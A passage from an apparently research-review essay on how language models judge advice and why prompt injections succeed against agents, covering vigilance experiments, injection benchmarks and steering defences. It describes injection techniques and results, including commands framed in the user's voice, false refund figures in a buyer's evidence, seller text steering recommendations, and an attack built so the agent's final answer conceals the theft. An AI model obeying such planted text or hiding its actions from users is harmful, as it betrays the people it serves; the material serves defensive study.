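Schwarz's students gave more weight to words that somebody had chosen for them, and these models gave less. The results are compatible, because the reader of a deliberate message learns both that the communicator thinks it worth attention and that the communicator wants to influence the reader. Schwarz's students could doubt whether the description of Hans K. was relevant, and a human author reduced that doubt. In the circle game every number is an estimate of the right answer, so it is clearly relevant, and the only doubt is whether it is honest. The models were in the position of the commuter on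 the train, who can be fairly sure that nobody is trying to fool him.

The game is also an easy test of vigilance. The prompt said that spying always reveals the opponent's real guess and stressed that advice does not have to be honest. A model could pass by taking both statements literally, without working out anyone's motives.

Asking the models to reason before revising made them more easily influenced. In three of four cases they moved over 60 per cent of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people had moved 34 per cent of the way for advice and 37 per cent for spied answers. Some of this larger shift may be sensible, since the models' first guesses were right less than half the time and people's were right 55 per cent of the time. Still, the models behaved a little like Tetlock and Boettger's students, who thought harder and used more of the information they had been given.

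### A formula for the vigilant listener

A second experiment compared models with a formula that the cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar and his colleagues had developed for people. The formula describes how much a listener should learn from a recommendation when the speaker may have something to gain.

Suppose the listener might take some action *a*, such as signing up for a credit card. The action is worth R_L(*a*) to the listener and R_S(*a*) to the speaker. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

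R_joint(*a*) = λ R_L(*a*) + (1 − λ) R_S(*a*).

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. The speaker imagines a trusting listener who takes an utterance *u* at face value and then does *a* with probability π_L(*a* | *u*). The better the expected result, the more likely the speaker is to say *u*:

P_S(*u* | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp[β Σ R_joint(*a*) π_L(*a* | *u*)],

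where the sum runs over the possible actions and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance. The vigilant listener then reasons backwards, from what the speaker said to how good the option probably is:

P_L(R_L | *u*) ∝ P(R_L) Σ P_S(*u* | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(λ),

where the sum runs over everything the listener thinks possible about the speaker's gain and benevolence.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. The card is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to the listener, or bad, worth −1. Not getting the card is worth 0 to both speaker and listener. The speaker says either "get it" or "don't", the trusting listener obeys, and β is 1.

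- If the speaker is wholly benevolent (λ = 1), they recommend a good card with probability 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.27. After a recommendation, the chance that the card is good is 0.73.
- If the speaker is half selfish (λ = 0.5) but earns nothing, the chance is 0.62.
- If the same speaker earns a bonus worth 4, they recommend a good card with probability 0.92 and a bad one with probability 0.82. The chance that the card is good is now only 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.82), or 0.53.

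A speaker influenced by the bonus would say "get it" in nearly every case, so the listener learns almost nothing from hearing it. A wholly benevolent speaker would say the same thing with or without the bonus, so the listener can ignore the bonus.

### Close matches in simple cases

Wu and colleagues wrote scenarios about credit cards, medicine and houses. In the credit card scenario, the person recommending the card was a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, a model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much each person cared about the listener and how much they would value the bonus. The researchers checked whether the formula, given those ratings, predicted the model's ratings of the offer.

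The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column compares the models' ratings of the offers with people's.

| Model | Match with the formula | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
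| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large ordinary models closely matched both the formula and people, so they evidently had the knowledge needed to discount a stranger with a $1,000 bonus. But matching the formula shows only that a model is consistent. The formula starts from each model's own opinions about who is trustworthy, so a model that trusted strangers too much could still match it closely.

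The design may also have made the models look more sensitive to motives than they are. Each model rated all 16 speakers in a single conversation, in which only the speaker and the size of the bonus changed. Schwarz's second experiment suggests that people would take this as a strong hint to use those two details, and a model may as well. The high correlations show that models can use information about motives when the questions draw attention to it, but they are weaker evidence that a model would consider motives unprompted.

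Surprisingly, the reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results. Its match with the formula was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user reported the recommendation and asked for help. In the second setting, which is usually the position of an agent that shops for somebody, the speaker's motives no longer affected the model's ratings in a sensible way. The match fell by only about 0.1 for the two OpenAI reasoning models. Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models 10 times per setting to save money, compared with at least 40 times for the others. The reasoning models' averages are therefore noisier, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall as large as DeepSeek-R1's.

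### Sponsored adverts

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. They had GPT-4o replace the brand names with general descriptions so that prior information about a product wouldn't influence the ratings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers, making each rating in a fresh context.

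The close match with the formula disappeared, with correlations ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 across 12 combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues then asked the model, in one added sentence, to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlations rose in all 12 cases, 8 of them significantly, and the highest was 0.31. Prompts about the speaker's goals or possible bias generally helped less.

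Results were worse for longer adverts. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one setting was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. However, half of Claude's correlations in this comparison are zero to about 15 decimal places, which looks more like the result of a formula making the same prediction for every advert than of Claude's perfect indifference.

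The low correlations don't show that the adverts fooled the models. All 300 speakers were sponsored, so their incentives differed less than a partner's and a stranger's do, which left less variation for the formula to predict. A sensible reader would also judge a product partly by the advert's description of it, which the formula leaves out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that information about a speaker's competence might explain some of the gap. They didn't ask people to rate the adverts, so nobody knows whether people's ratings would match the formula any better.

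### Agents that take advice

Later studies have extended this work more than they have replicated it. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to language teaching, still using older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models changed their translations less after a teacher deliberately corrected them than after the teacher accidentally revealed an answer. If that result is sound, it suggests that the models discount advice indiscriminately, since a teacher's corrections are normally meant to help.

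In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured their actions instead of their ratings. The agents had to find a safe game download among infected websites, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding scams, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent suggestions, which were meant to help in one version and to mislead in another. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

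The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Without advice they succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Helpful advice raised their success rate to 91 per cent, and malicious advice lowered it by an average of 41 points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points when searching for a download but only 10 when choosing code. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of which were searches for a download.

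The agents could still tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate suggested actions from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models fail because they trust naively, not because they are unable to judge. Wu and colleagues found the same gap between ability and behavior, with models using motives well when the questions pointed to them.

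Trust in an adviser isn't quite a presumption of relevance, though. A suggestion about which link to click is obviously relevant, and the agent's mistake is to follow it. A tendency to agree would lead to the same mistake. In *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models a picture and had them work out in conversation whether the pictures differed. The models often overlooked evidence in their own picture to agree with their partner. Adjusting the models' internal states to make them less sycophantic reduced these errors.

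Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a notice that the suggestion might be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the suggestion was right. The second, which they call a *vigilance harness*, is software that keeps the advice away from the part of the system that chooses an action. One call to the model extracts the suggested action, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third picks an action as if there had been no advice. The software adjusts its trust in the adviser according to the ratings and compares that trust with an estimate of how well the agent does alone.

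Against malicious advice, the notice recovered 18 points on average and the harness 36. But when the advice was good, the notice lowered performance by 16 points and the harness by 17. Since good advice had raised performance by only 20 points, agents with the harness did little better with a helpful adviser than with none. Robinson and colleagues say that the harness largely retains the benefit of good advice, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The harness seems mainly to have taught the agents to rely on their own judgement. Robinson and colleagues attribute the loss to settings that favoured the agent's own judgement, because the models were already good at the tasks.

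### An experiment that would join the two literatures

Schwarz and colleagues varied how a text was selected but tested only people. When Wu and colleagues tested models, they varied who was speaking and what the speaker stood to gain. An experiment could combine the two approaches by giving an agent the same text with different accounts of how the text reached it.

Suppose an agent must choose between two hotels that suit its user about equally well. One sentence in its context reports that the first hotel has renovated its rooftop pool, and the user has never mentioned swimming. The agent also reads one of three explanations:

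- the user picked this sentence out of the hotel's listing;
- a program drew it at random from the 200 sentences in the listing;
- the hotel paid the booking site to display it.

The researchers would then measure how much more often the agent picks the first hotel with the sentence than without it. The sentence is true and harmless in every version, so doubts about honesty couldn't explain a difference between the user's choice and the random draw.

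If the agent presumes relevance, the sentence should have the most influence when the user picked it, since that suggests the user cares about pools after all, and much less when a program drew it at random. If text in context shifts the output regardless of its origin, all three versions should have about the same effect. Relevance theory makes no firm prediction about the sentence the hotel paid for. The hotel presumably chose something guests like, but a reader might also wonder why it didn't advertise its location.

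The user's choice gives the sentence authority as well as relevance, so a model that responded only to who was speaking could produce the same pattern. A fourth version, in which a different customer picked the sentence while planning a different trip, would help separate the two. That customer has no authority over the agent, but the sentence still mattered to somebody, so an agent that reasons like the overhearer should give it a little more weight than the random one.

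The earlier studies suggest several precautions. The layout and the tool label should stay the same in every version, whereas Schwarz used a paragraph in one version and a printout in another. Each version should run in a fresh context, so that the agent can't see what the researchers are varying. In another group of runs, the researchers should replace the explanation with a plain warning to read carefully. They should also check separately that the model has understood the explanation, and give the task to people to learn how large a discount to expect.

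Researchers could run the agent enough times to detect a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in how often it picks the hotel. They would need roughly 390 runs of each version, preferably spread over many different sentences, compared with the 11 students per group in Schwarz's study.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest study is *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), in which o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral evaluated 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. When the source was hidden, the models largely agreed with one another. When the prompt attributed the same statements to another model or to a person of a particular nationality, they no longer did. A few words about a text's origin can therefore change how a model judges it. But the study didn't vary why the models were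 shown the statements, or require the models to act on them.

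## Which injected texts succeed against agents

Researchers have compared how well different wordings of planted text work against agents. If agents presume relevance, a planted command should succeed most often when it seems to be part of the user's task. If they mistake who is speaking, it should succeed most often when it sounds like the user. If any text in context shifts the output, an attacker's words should appear in an agent's emails and payments even when the planted text contains no request.

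### Scoring an attack

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The agent works with simulated bank accounts, office files, Slack messages or travel bookings. Each test pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in something the agent will read. Separate checkers then score the user's task and the attacker's (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, 2026). InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues also published in 2024, applies similar scoring to single tool calls.

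*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most such benchmarks, the attacker wants the agent to carry out a separate task. A low attack success rate on them therefore suggests that agents resist irrelevant commands, but it is little evidence of how they handle text that appears to be part of the user's task.

### Rates for leading models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a success rate of zero across 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

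If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. But about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 attempts, so some situations were much harder to exploit than others, which the average rate does not show.

Later models did better. Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports that attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.1 in September. Most experiments comparing kinds of injected text used weaker models than these, so they are better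 evidence of why injections work than of how often they work now.

### What people plant on the web

Khodayari and colleagues surveyed injections that site owners and others had written for their own purposes. They found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators wrote 81 per cent of these injections, and people posting comments and similar content wrote only 2 per cent. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

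Most of the injections had crude aims. Across all their sources, the researchers classed 8,894 of the 15,387 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense, and only 13 as attempts to steal data. People also reused each other's text or their own, so 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the total.

Of the injections, 99 per cent told the model to abandon its current task, and 43 per cent included text meant to free it from its restrictions. The injections were found by searching for known phrasings, which favours such open commands, so attackers may disguise their text as part of a task more often than these figures suggest.

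They then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, each time asking for a summary of the page. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs. Unrelated commands that openly interrupt the task evidently rarely work, even against fairly ordinary models. In six cases a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, which is evidence that obedience doesn't always come from misreading the source.

Models also obeyed more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9 per cent of the time) than when they received its HTML code (1.1 per cent). Khodayari and colleagues think the code helps models resist because it reveals that somebody hid the instruction. A model that presumed relevance might well discount text that no human visitor was meant to see. But the code also surrounds the instruction with much more text, which on the deflationary view should make models less likely to obey it, and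 some models failed to produce any summary because the code was too long for them.

### The same attack through different channels

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use a computer's files, email and chat accounts. They installed it on a real server and gave it test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker had five goals, such as sending private files to a stranger or switching off the firewall. The table gives the attack success rates with five models running the agent.

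| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Document on the computer (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
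| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Defenses failed completely in group chat because OpenClaw put messages to the agent from anyone in the group into the context with the user's label, whereas documents and emails arrived with a tool label. The software had therefore already confused the roles before the models read the messages. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. The label may not be the only cause, since the chat messages also addressed the agent directly and the texts in other channels mostly didn't. Sending identical messages under a tool label would show how much the label matters.

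The repository attacks are a separate category. Once the agent had installed the attacker's package, the code inside it ran and caused the harm, whether or not the model obeyed any text.

The other three channels make a fairer comparison, because each carried the same ten framings and five goals. The document was a to-do list that the user had asked the agent to complete, so the agent could have treated a harmful item as partly authorized by the user. That can't be the whole explanation, since the user had also asked the agent to follow the tutorial's steps, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed an injection there. The attacker's text was another item in the to-do list, whereas in the tutorial it was separate from the steps, for example in a footnote or comment. Looking like part of the work may have helped the injections in the list, as the inheritance view predicts.

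Zhao and colleagues chose ten framings from a collection of 77 after pilot runs. The framings ranged from fabricated approvals and policy changes to harmful steps at the end of ordinary checklists. The main results average over all ten, so we can't tell from them whether false authority worked better than hiding a harmful step among ordinary ones.

### The user's voice and the user's task

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), a study of whether users would notice an attack, comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested several kinds of injection on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. One kind just stated the attacker's command, and another presented it as an urgent message from the user. The study also tested each kind with added text that presented the command as part of the user's task, to be dealt with before returning to the original request. The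 table gives the attack success rates without any defence.

| Model | Plain command | Placed within the user's task | In the user's voice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3% | 23% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4% | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 17% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 25% | 42% | 50% |

Plain commands almost always failed, even though they were in the agent's context like the other injected texts, so presence in the context explains very little of these attacks' success. Writing the injected text in the user's voice helped most with every model, as the role-confusion view predicts, though on Llama and GPT-4o-mini connecting it to the task helped nearly as much.

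Commands that looked like system notices succeeded only 3 to 9 per cent of the time, even though system instructions outrank the user's. The models may have mistaken injected commands for the user's instructions much more readily than for the system's, or they may have learned to distrust such notices.

The second column supports the inheritance view less than it seems to, because the added text told the agent when to carry out the command but not why the user's task required it. The text may have worked as one more firm instruction. The message in the user's voice was also urgent, so the third column combines two changes. With every model, the two framings together produced a smaller gain than the sum of their separate gains, though the difference was tiny on Llama. Both framings may convey some of the same information to the model, such as that it is expected to act.

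To test whether users would notice an attack, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o check each final answer for any sign of the attacker's task. They call a success *covert* if the answer doesn't reveal it. In 68 per cent of covert successes, the agent had returned to the user's task before answering, whereas in 71 per cent of the successes that the answer revealed, it had stopped after the attacker's task. The researchers attribute this to agents' tendency to summarise whatever they did last, so an agent can leave out a theft without intending to hide it. An attack they designed to exploit this tendency succeeded covertly in 18 to 38 per cent of cases, compared with 10 to 35 per cent for the best earlier attack.

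### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have varied relevance and authority independently while keeping everything else the same. The simplest way would be to keep the planted text fixed and change the user's request. Suppose a hotel page tells the agent to email the guest's itinerary to some address. The command looks useful if the user has asked for an airport transfer, but not if the user only wants to know whether breakfast is included. The page and the harm are the same in both cases, so any difference in how often the agent obeys would have to come from the request.

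Researchers would then repeat both cases with the command in the user's voice. They would also need a version that mentions the address and the itinerary without asking for anything, to measure how much the words alone affect what the agent writes. If relevance has its own effect, the transfer request should raise the success rate whether or not the command is in the user's voice.

Distinguishing a success rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent would take roughly 750 runs of each version. AgentDojo already has about that many pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and people could rate how closely the two are related in each pair. This would be an easy first test, although the goals also differ in other ways that could affect the success rate.

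*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) provides part of a better comparison. It sorts injections by how far the user's task depends on untrusted content: the agent can finish without reading it, has to work through instructions mixed with the attacker's, or needs a value that the attacker has changed. In 65 of its tasks, the injection is presented as necessary for the user's task, and the user's instructions range from generic to specific. Also varying the apparent speaker would bring the design close to the comparison needed.

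### False claims inside the task

Zhang and colleagues kept the topic fixed and varied what the planted text was meant to make the agent believe. In one of their cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The planted text in the buyer's evidence presents $1,074.99 as the correct refund in different ways.

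In the text, the buyer can ask for that sum outright or misstate something the agent needs to know to decide. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,343 such texts for 90 cases and tried them on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. All the texts for a given case had the same source and the same harmful result.

| What the text misstates or demands | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% |
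| Which actions are possible | 19.0% |
| The current facts | 18.6% |
| The outcome to pursue | 15.0% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% |
| What a figure or observation means | 12.4% |

Three kinds of false claim worked better than asking for the outcome, which is closest to an ordinary injected command. Role confusion can't easily explain why a buyer's false statement about the authorised refund works, because the buyer doesn't need to sound like the user. The agent only has to believe the buyer about something the user told it to determine from the record.

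The inheritance view fits this case better, because all these texts bear on the decision, so a reader looking for useful information will find some. But the texts that failed were relevant too, so the experiment can't measure what relevance contributed. It does show that the agents didn't simply use whatever looked useful. On a sample of the attacks, GLM-5 showed no sign of engaging with the planted text in 61.5 per cent of runs and openly resisted it in another 25.1 per cent. When GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 resisted, they nearly always cited the source the user had named.

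Both models were most likely to point out manipulation when the text demanded an outcome. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 69.2 per cent of the cases where it resisted such a demand. Both models were least likely to point out manipulation when the text contained false facts or misleading interpretations, which look like the material an agent normally works with.

### Sellers who write for the agent

A seller's text can be relevant and entirely true and still work against the user. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied agents that offer suggestions without being asked. The attacker provides one of three options, such as a product or trip. It controls only the text about its own option, cannot change the facts about any option, and knows nothing about the user.

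The injected text steers which option the agent recommends, how the agent connects that option to the user's circumstances, and what further help it offers. The text contains no personal details, because the agent already has them. If the hotel with the rooftop pool used such text, the agent might base its recommendation on the user's earlier mention of swimming for a bad back.

Wang and colleagues compared this text with neutral text in three test environments, using GPT-5 as the agent and six other models or copies of GPT-5 to simulate the user. The injection made the simulated user more likely to choose the provider's option in all 18 combinations, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. An accurate connection to the user's needs mattered more than extra detail about the offer.

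This is persuasion by relevance, but the agent supplies most of the relevance. In Wilson and Sperber's theory, a hearer also looks for how a remark matters to them. Here the text instructs the agent to do that search, so it may succeed simply because the agent follows instructions. A comparison with a seller's page that describes the pool attractively but gives the agent no instructions would help separate these explanations. The users were also models, which may be easier to persuade than people with their own money at stake.

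### Three routes from text to action

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) distinguishes three ways planted text can affect an agent's actions. In a *tool hijack*, the agent makes a tool call the attacker chose, such as sending an email the user didn't request. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent makes a call the task needs but uses a value the attacker supplied, such as a different account number. In *contamination*, injected text leaks into a legitimate call the attacker wasn't targeting.

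His defence changes the model's hidden states while it reads tool output. To build it, he recorded the hidden states for pairs of runs that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, and took the average difference as a direction. Subtracting this direction should make the model less likely to follow instructions, and adding it back should make it more likely. He kept only directions that passed such tests. For every token of tool output, the defence then replaces the hidden state *h* with

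*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ (*h* − ασ*d*) / ‖*h* − ασ*d*‖,

where *d* is the direction, σ is the usual spread of hidden states along it and α sets the strength. The division and multiplication restore the hidden state to its original length, so that only its direction changes.

On 180 AgentDojo cases, this *steering* cut the attack success rate of five open models from 10–49 per cent to 0.6–7.9 per cent. The models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their ability to complete ordinary tasks. Some of the protection may come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction. In one test, attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1 per cent with random directions of the same size, but the test used only six random directions.

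With steering, tool hijacks nearly disappeared. When Russinovich tried 24 framings on each of 18 cases with gpt-oss-20b, at least one framing still worked in 3 cases. A model apparently treats the planted text as something to act on while reading it, and steering stops this.

Whether injected text succeeds because the model mistakes it for the user's depends on the model. In gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues used for their trials, moving the hidden states along the direction that distinguishes users from tools changed how often attacks succeeded. In Qwen3-30B it didn't, and text that a role probe rated as more user-like was no more likely to succeed. Qwen seems able to treat a passage as an instruction without taking it for the user's. Yu and colleagues likewise found that directions which reduced obedience in one channel transferred poorly to others, which would be surprising if a single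 general representation of the speaker controlled obedience in every channel.

Claiming more authority did not always make the planted text more effective. gpt-oss-20b obeyed the text more often as the claimed authority increased, but Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air obeyed most often at an intermediate level. With the strongest claims, Gemma accepted manipulated arguments in none of 72 attempts. Some models may treat excessive insistence as a warning sign.

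Parameter manipulation was harder to stop. Steering stopped most fixed attacks of this kind and cut their success rate against GLM-4.5-Air from 81 to 2 per cent. But the search over 24 framings still succeeded in 13 of the 18 cases with gpt-oss-20b, mostly with bland corrections that claimed no special authority. Steering reduced the success rate of authoritative-sounding attacks by 65 to 79 per cent, but that of a bare instruction by only 34 per cent.

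Russinovich traced the difference to when the model chooses a value. A probe on the hidden states of the planted text predicted barely better than chance whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. Prediction was much more accurate once the model was writing the value. Between reading the planted text and writing the value, the model usually quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then accepted it.

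This sequence fits the inheritance view fairly well. The agent needs an account number, finds a sentence about account numbers, and assumes it is there for that purpose. The mechanisms described by the other views could also contribute. The model is more likely to repeat a number it has just quoted, and once a sentence has entered its reasoning, it may trust that sentence as it does its own thoughts. Steering only the tool output would miss both effects.

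Contamination is the case that the deflationary view explains best, since nobody asked for the text to appear where it did. It was also very rare. On the two models Russinovich studied most closely, it occurred almost only in one collection of tool records, where his detector gave false alarms even without an attack. This measure would miss any influence that didn't copy the attacker's words, so the result doesn't rule out subtler effects on what agents write.

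After steering, attacks on gpt-oss-20b in AgentDojo succeeded only in tasks where the user had told the agent to act on a document's contents. None succeeded in the other 141 cases, compared with 39 per cent before steering. The banking tasks were the hardest to defend against an attacker who kept revising the text, and the most successful injection there was a false item on a bill that the user wanted paid. The agent was right that the bill mattered, and it could know who had written the bill and still have no reason to doubt the amount.

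## Whether training can teach models what to disregard

An agent has to read bills to pay them, but if it trusts every line, it may pay an attacker. Training should therefore aim for *calibrated disregard*, which means ignoring content as often as its likely usefulness and risk warrant.

### When to act on a text

Suppose that acting on a passage helps the user with probability *p*, in which case it is worth *B*, and otherwise does harm *C*. Both amounts are relative to ignoring the passage. The average gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, so the agent should act only if

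*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The table applies this rule to the hotel page, with invented numbers.

| Possible action | *p* | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the confirmation code on the booking site | 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Email the itinerary to the unknown address | 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | No |
| Prefer this hotel because of its pool | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | No |
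| Rebook because a comment says the conference has moved | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | No |
| Check the organiser's site because of the same comment | 0.20 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |

The last two rows concern the same comment, with the same 20 per cent chance of being true. That chance is far too low to justify rebooking but easily high enough to justify spending a minute on the organiser's site. So an agent has to decide whether to disregard a passage separately for each action the passage might prompt.

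Attackers make calibration harder because they can change *p*. If agents entered a code whenever a page included a request for one, attackers would write more pages with such requests, and a smaller share of the requests would help the user. A model that was well calibrated for the web it was trained on could therefore comply too often a year later.

### What an alarm is worth

Many developers put a filter in front of the agent to remove pages that seem to contain injections. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains an injection, and that the filter flags 95 per cent of injected pages and 2 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 95 of the 100 injected pages and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of the 2,093 flagged pages contain an injection.

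A flagged page is therefore 21 times as likely to be clean as injected. By the rule above, discarding it makes sense only if reading an injected page would do more than 21 times as much harm as reading a clean one does good. That may be true for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that only writes summaries. The expected harm also depends on how often the model obeys injections, so a filter is less useful for a model that resists them well.

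Injections may be much rarer than one page in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million, though their search missed some. At that rate, about one alarm in 2,600 would flag a real injection.

A false alarm rate of 2 per cent is also optimistic. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five filters on harmless prompts from two safety tests. The best wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of them and the worst 65.9 per cent. Prompts in safety tests are probably harder to classify than ordinary web pages, but an agent reads many pages during one task, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

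### Practice with distractors

Telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant text recovers only part of the lost accuracy, and the instruction has to be in every prompt. Training could teach the model to ignore such text without being told. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* tests this with GSM-DC, a set of computer-generated maths problems whose distractors are irrelevant by construction.

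The generator begins with a network of quantities, in which each arrow means that one quantity is needed to calculate another. It picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others that the chain doesn't depend on. Finally, it turns everything into sentences and shuffles them. In one problem, the sentences give the number of supermarkets of various brands on several campuses, and the question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. A sentence about the Engineering Campus is irrelevant, but it looks just like the sentences that matter, so it can be identified only by working back from the question.

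Models of the time did badly on these problems. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with every step right fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with fifteen. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26 to 2 per cent. The researchers also fitted a curve in which the error rate is proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, so distractors did more harm when the reasoning was longer. But the exact values are doubtful, because a δ of 0.49 implies nearly four times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, whereas Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57 to 81 per cent.

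The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. Different versions of the model were trained on problems with no distractors, a few, more, many, or a mixture. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16–22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps |
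|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not reduce accuracy on problems without them. A model that had only learned to discard a large share of the sentences would have failed on the latter, where every sentence mattered. The model seems to have learned to work out which information is needed to answer a question, at least for problems of this kind.

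Training with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points and left the model worse at long problems than training with none. The researchers conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, but they don't explain why an easy version of the training would make the model worse. Even the best version of the model solved fewer than one in five of the longer problems with distractors. Adding a search over possible next steps, guided by a second model trained to spot bad ones, raised the share solved to 24 per cent.

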